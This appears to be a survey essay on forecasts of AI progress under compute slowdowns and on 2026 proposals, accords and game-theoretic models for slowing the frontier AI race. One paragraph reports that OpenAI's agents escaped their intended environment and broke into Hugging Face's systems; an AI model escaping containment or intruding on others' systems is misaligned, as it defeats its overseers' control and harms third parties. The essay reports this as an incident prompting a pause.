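Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that slower growth in computing capacity would cause a long delay in AI progress. The paper measures progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven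 months.

In one model, AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given reliability, depends on training compute and algorithms. Better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need chips for experiments. Given that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the time horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly in the future. Under that projection, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple continuation of the trend suggests.

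The result depends heavily on algorithmic progress. The table starts from fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress, then halves the growth in compute.

| Compute | Algorithms | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 7 months |
| 2.5 times a year | slow down in proportion | 12.3 months |
| 2.5 times a year | still 3 times a year | 9.4 months |
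| 2.5 times a year | 6 times a year | 7 months |

Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions correspond to the second row. The historical data can't show whether these assumptions are right, because the number of researchers and spending on them grew at the same time as compute. If those two factors mattered more than experiments, the third row would be closer to the truth.

Benchmark results since 2024 don't yet suggest that AI progress is slowing. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, which has risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than Epoch AI's earlier trend had implied. However, the leading developers' own compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year, so the effect of slower compute growth will be clearer once they can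 no longer expand that quickly.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, concludes that diminishing returns to compute will eventually bring developers with small budgets close to the best models, even if the richest companies keep expanding exponentially faster than they do. The paper assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text, and that differences in loss are a reasonable guide to differences in capability. Under these assumptions, each further multiple of compute lowers the loss by less.

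For example, suppose two developers both start with a model like Chinchilla, whose loss is 0.157 above the minimum in the corrected Chinchilla formula. One keeps its budget fixed and gains only from better algorithms and cheaper chips, which together multiply its effective compute by about four each year. The other also raises its spending 2.5-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Under the formula, the gap between their losses grows to 0.029 after three years, then shrinks to 0.025 after five and 0.010 after ten.

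A small gap in loss can still matter a great deal. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so half a percentage point doubles the length of the task. This is largely why the two papers give such different impressions, because one measures how long a task a model can finish and the other measures how well it predicts text. Reinforcement learning also weakens Gundlach and colleagues' argument, because a model that learns by attempting problems is no longer just predicting the same kind of text. Buyers on OpenRouter abandon models that are only months old, so they evidently think small differences matter.

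Efficiency gains would soften a slowdown for most users. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, and that prices have fallen faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. During a shortage, companies could reserve the largest models for work that justifies the price, such as programming, and serve other users with smaller models that would soon match the larger ones.

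AI could also make up for scarce chips by speeding up research. In the table above, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to cancel out the halved growth in compute. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That pace can't last, because use would grow 4,000-fold in a year. Heavy use also doesn't show how much faster the researchers are working, and agents run on the same chips that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI can't improve its own software without more compute, so their forecast isn't evidence against that possibility.

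The other way to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute is for AI to make the world rich enough to pay for more chips and factories. Once the headroom is gone, that growth would require spending to roughly triple each year, even if chips became 30% more cost-effective annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's world output. To match the 2029 figure, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow ninetyfold from its August level. Their revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, and would reach that figure after three more years of slightly faster growth. But customers would then be paying the two companies about 8% of today's world output, which they could afford only if AI had raised their own output by much more than the small productivity gains that Furman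 found in 2026.

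## July to December 2026: proposals to slow the race

While chip and memory shortages slowed the growth of computing capacity, people at the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow AI development on purpose. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

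The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building AI. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for coordination later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

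The government had already held up individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed what it could do. Each delay affected only one company, while the signers wanted a way to slow all frontier development.

### Amodei's two essays

Some chief executives had described the same problem in January. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

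In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed a plan in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis soon voiced support. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

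Amodei (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself, according to Parekh. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

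According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the new plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

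The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must also form their internal teams by then. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The board reviews are also set for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The government's AI task force must write a report on the technology's risks and opportunities. One of the task force's aims is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

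| Proposal | Limit on speed or size | Safety checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | none yet, only tools for setting one later | none | request to the US government |
| Amodei's September call | governments and companies would govern the pace | evaluators inside companies | none so far |
| White House Accord, September | none | controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | voluntary, no penalties |
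| Amodei's November plan | 60- to 90-day wait, power to block risky training | risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators | binding if Congress passes it |

Only the November plan sets a specific speed limit. Its power to block training could also limit a model's size in particular cases. The Accord would let a company double its computing capacity every month if it could get enough chips.

### Can a company slow down alone?

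The executives' statements are weak evidence that they feel trapped, because a slowdown might suit them anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might like a rule that preserves its lead. OpenAI and SpaceX had a different reason to welcome a slowdown, which could give them time to catch up.

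In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause shows that a company can slow down alone after a sufficiently alarming incident. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Pachocki warned that no company had solved safety well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

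Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily and asked Congress to require a 60- to 90-day wait of everyone. The length of the voluntary wait also suggests how long a delay a company thinks it can tolerate on its own. If a wait delayed a company's next model by the same number of days, and its old model lost market share at the typical OpenRouter rate (half in 12 weeks), the old model would lose about 11% of its share during a 14-day wait and 39% to 52% during a 60- to 90-day wait. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company could do other useful work in the meantime.

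Nobody has offered to buy fewer chips, and the largest cloud companies still plan to raise their spending in 2027. This suggests that companies can tolerate short delays and partial pauses on their own but seem unwilling to give up months of progress unless their rivals do too.

### Gan's model of three developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster rivals would go without a common rule than with one. His model covers a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

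Each of three developers divides its compute among serving customers, making models more capable and researching safety. The risk of catastrophe rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing a year ahead of both rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

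A developer has to decide whether to accept another month of delay. The month costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because money comes later, and 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls, or 2.75% in total. In return, the industry becomes safer. But a developer that delays alone slows only one of the three systems, so it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. (Hazard is the danger added up over time, and small amounts are nearly the same as probabilities.) It therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would remove at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. The general formula is

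required reduction = n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π

where n is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the prize depends on timing and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

Under a common rule, all developers wait together, so their chances of winning stay the same. They then lose only the 0.25% from a month's delay, so they accept it for a safety gain 33 times smaller than they would need without the rule.

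| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
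| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to a complete halt in capability research. Milder limits achieve much less. Cutting developers' research share from 50% to 25% would lengthen takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because research has diminishing returns and total compute keeps doubling every six months.

Removing the prize from the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule brings. That share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each developer count the full danger of its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterward accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The two shares average 65%. Rivalry for the prize and disregard for the danger to others make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between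 them.

When there are more developers, each one races harder because it has more rivals to take the prize from. This result assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more developers does not always make each one race harder, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

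If all developers published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some discoveries secret. Publishing everything would also give their discoveries to foreign rivals.

A developer that slows down alone does little to reduce the chance of catastrophe. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and that chance falls to 57%. The reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

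Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. If audits led every developer to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But each developer would respond to the greater safety by also putting more compute into capability research, so the Accord could make development safer without slowing it.

### What Gan assumed

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgments. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ, the strength of the contest, to produce that behavior. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to spend this much, but it isn't evidence that competition makes real companies do so. The 69 months follow from the same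 assumptions.

Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 25% reduces the contest's average share of the explanation from 65% to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience alone would make developers in the model spend at least half their compute on capability research, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5% to 10%, although those estimates were not specifically about a fast takeoff.

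Gan's model also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff and assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do. Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. World capacity growing 2.5-fold a year would increase only about 190-fold in that time, and developers that stopped improving their products would have trouble paying even for that. A long slowdown would therefore probably reduce the growth of compute too.

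### What rivals can see

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot react when a rival speeds up. Companies also decide only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which creates both threats and opportunities for cooperation.

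*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. Suppose another month of progress raises a firm's profits by 3% if its rival does not advance, but by only 1% if both do. A single owner of both firms would stop when a month of progress carried a 1% risk of disaster. Separate firms may continue until the risk reaches 3%. If they can see each other perfectly, they will not go past 3%, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

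A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped weakens this restraint. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. If they learn fairly quickly, each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot by an amount that shrinks as detection gets faster. A firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has little reason to stop itself. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

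*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time and restart after a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, and disaster can happen only while the leading AI system is ahead of that knowledge. For example, suppose both firms' profits grow 10% a year when they race, and safety knowledge advances at 60% of the racing pace. If both firms stay level with safety knowledge, their profits grow 6% a year with no risk. Both do better by holding back if racing carries more than a 4% yearly risk of disaster.

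That doesn't guarantee that they will hold back. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the danger is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models until release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

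| Model | What a firm can learn about its rival during the race | When restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | nothing it can act on | a rule binds everyone, or everyone publishes everything |
| *Racing to Ruin* | whether the rival has stopped, at once or after a delay | detection is fast and trust is high |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | its current capability, at once or after a delay | the danger is high, or moderate if each expects the other to hold back |

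These results suggest that evaluators inside companies could do more than catch unsafe models. If they could confirm to rivals that a company had really slowed down, the rivals would be more likely to slow down too. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so the new auditors may do little to build that trust. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases danger, but teams in their model could not respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

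### People playing a development race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The main analysis covers 338 participants. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points. But the more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the greater their chance of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

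The rules strongly reward being slightly ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose opponent always plays safe can do the same and tie, which is worth 59 points. A single unsafe choice wins the race and is worth about 99 points on average after allowing for the 10% risk. Always playing unsafe is worth only 12. But if the opponent always plays unsafe, doing the same is slightly better than always playing safe, by 6.8 points to 5.4.

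The researchers had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the effect was not significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

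Every participant competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave with less competition. The link between falling behind and taking risks emerged only after the original predictions failed. Testing it requires a new experiment that randomly puts some players behind.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the race. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the likely payoff. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or just changing the required answer format, could change their later choices. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to their opponents and to being behind. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent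 effect across models. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested, and the results are weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

Even the human experiment differs greatly from the situation of a real AI company. Participants knew exactly which choice was unsafe and how large the risk was. Only the winner could suffer for taking risks, while the catastrophes in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's model harm everyone. A company that comes second can still sell its product, and company managers answer to investors, employees and courts. The tendency to copy a rival's risky choice could plausibly carry over to companies, since it doesn't depend on the game's particular numbers, but the experiment gives no reason to expect an effect of the same size.

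### Why a pause gets harder to check

A slowdown that binds every American company would leave foreign competitors free to continue. Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. In his example, the follower is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed.

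If both countries stop developing more capable models but keep adding chips, cheating gets easier. With compute doubling every six months, each country has eight times as much after 18 months. A secret project that would have needed 10% of a country's compute at the start would need only 1.25% by then, making it easier to hide. If it used more compute, it could instead finish much faster.

In Gan's example, a secret project would at first need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but only 5.7 months after two years. That leaves the other country less time to notice and respond, so it needs more inspections to deter cheating. At some point, the burden of inspections outweighs the agreement's benefit to one of the countries.

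| Conditions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do more safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it never starts |

The assumed costs and national payoffs affect the exact number of months but not the underlying problem. A proposal by the AI Futures Project includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the best case in the table. Limiting the number of new chips as well would let a pause last longer, but it would require far more of both countries than the current talks between Trump and Xi do.

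Inspectors would also need access to buildings. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center, and its highest estimate is almost four times its lowest. A range that wide could hide a large secret project. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, as well as count them.

### The case against slowing

Amodei opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Gan's example gives this concern some support. In it, certain safety rules in the leading country lower that country's own risk but raise the world's if the follower keeps racing, because the follower catches up when AI is already very capable. One such rule, a delay before new models can help with research, resembles Amodei's proposed wait. The American lead in computing capacity may leave room for some delay, though the lead in models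 is much smaller.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns who would benefit from the rules. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 25% of the revenue of a startup with $200 million a year. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most capable models, since those companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. They would still have to set the threshold, and the largest companies would lobby over it. Agreements among rivals to slow down could also break antitrust law. Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

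Slowing the frontier would also delay the benefits of better AI, including the large gains Amodei expects in medicine and poverty reduction. If chips kept accumulating during a pause, progress could then resume very quickly, as in the hardware overhang that Sandberg described in 2010. In Gan's first model, compute would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause, and research would restart at four times its earlier speed.

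Slowing down would be worth its drawbacks if the extra time made AI much safer. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. He chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's scenario, and nobody has measured the real one. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and developers in the model would have no reason to do it.
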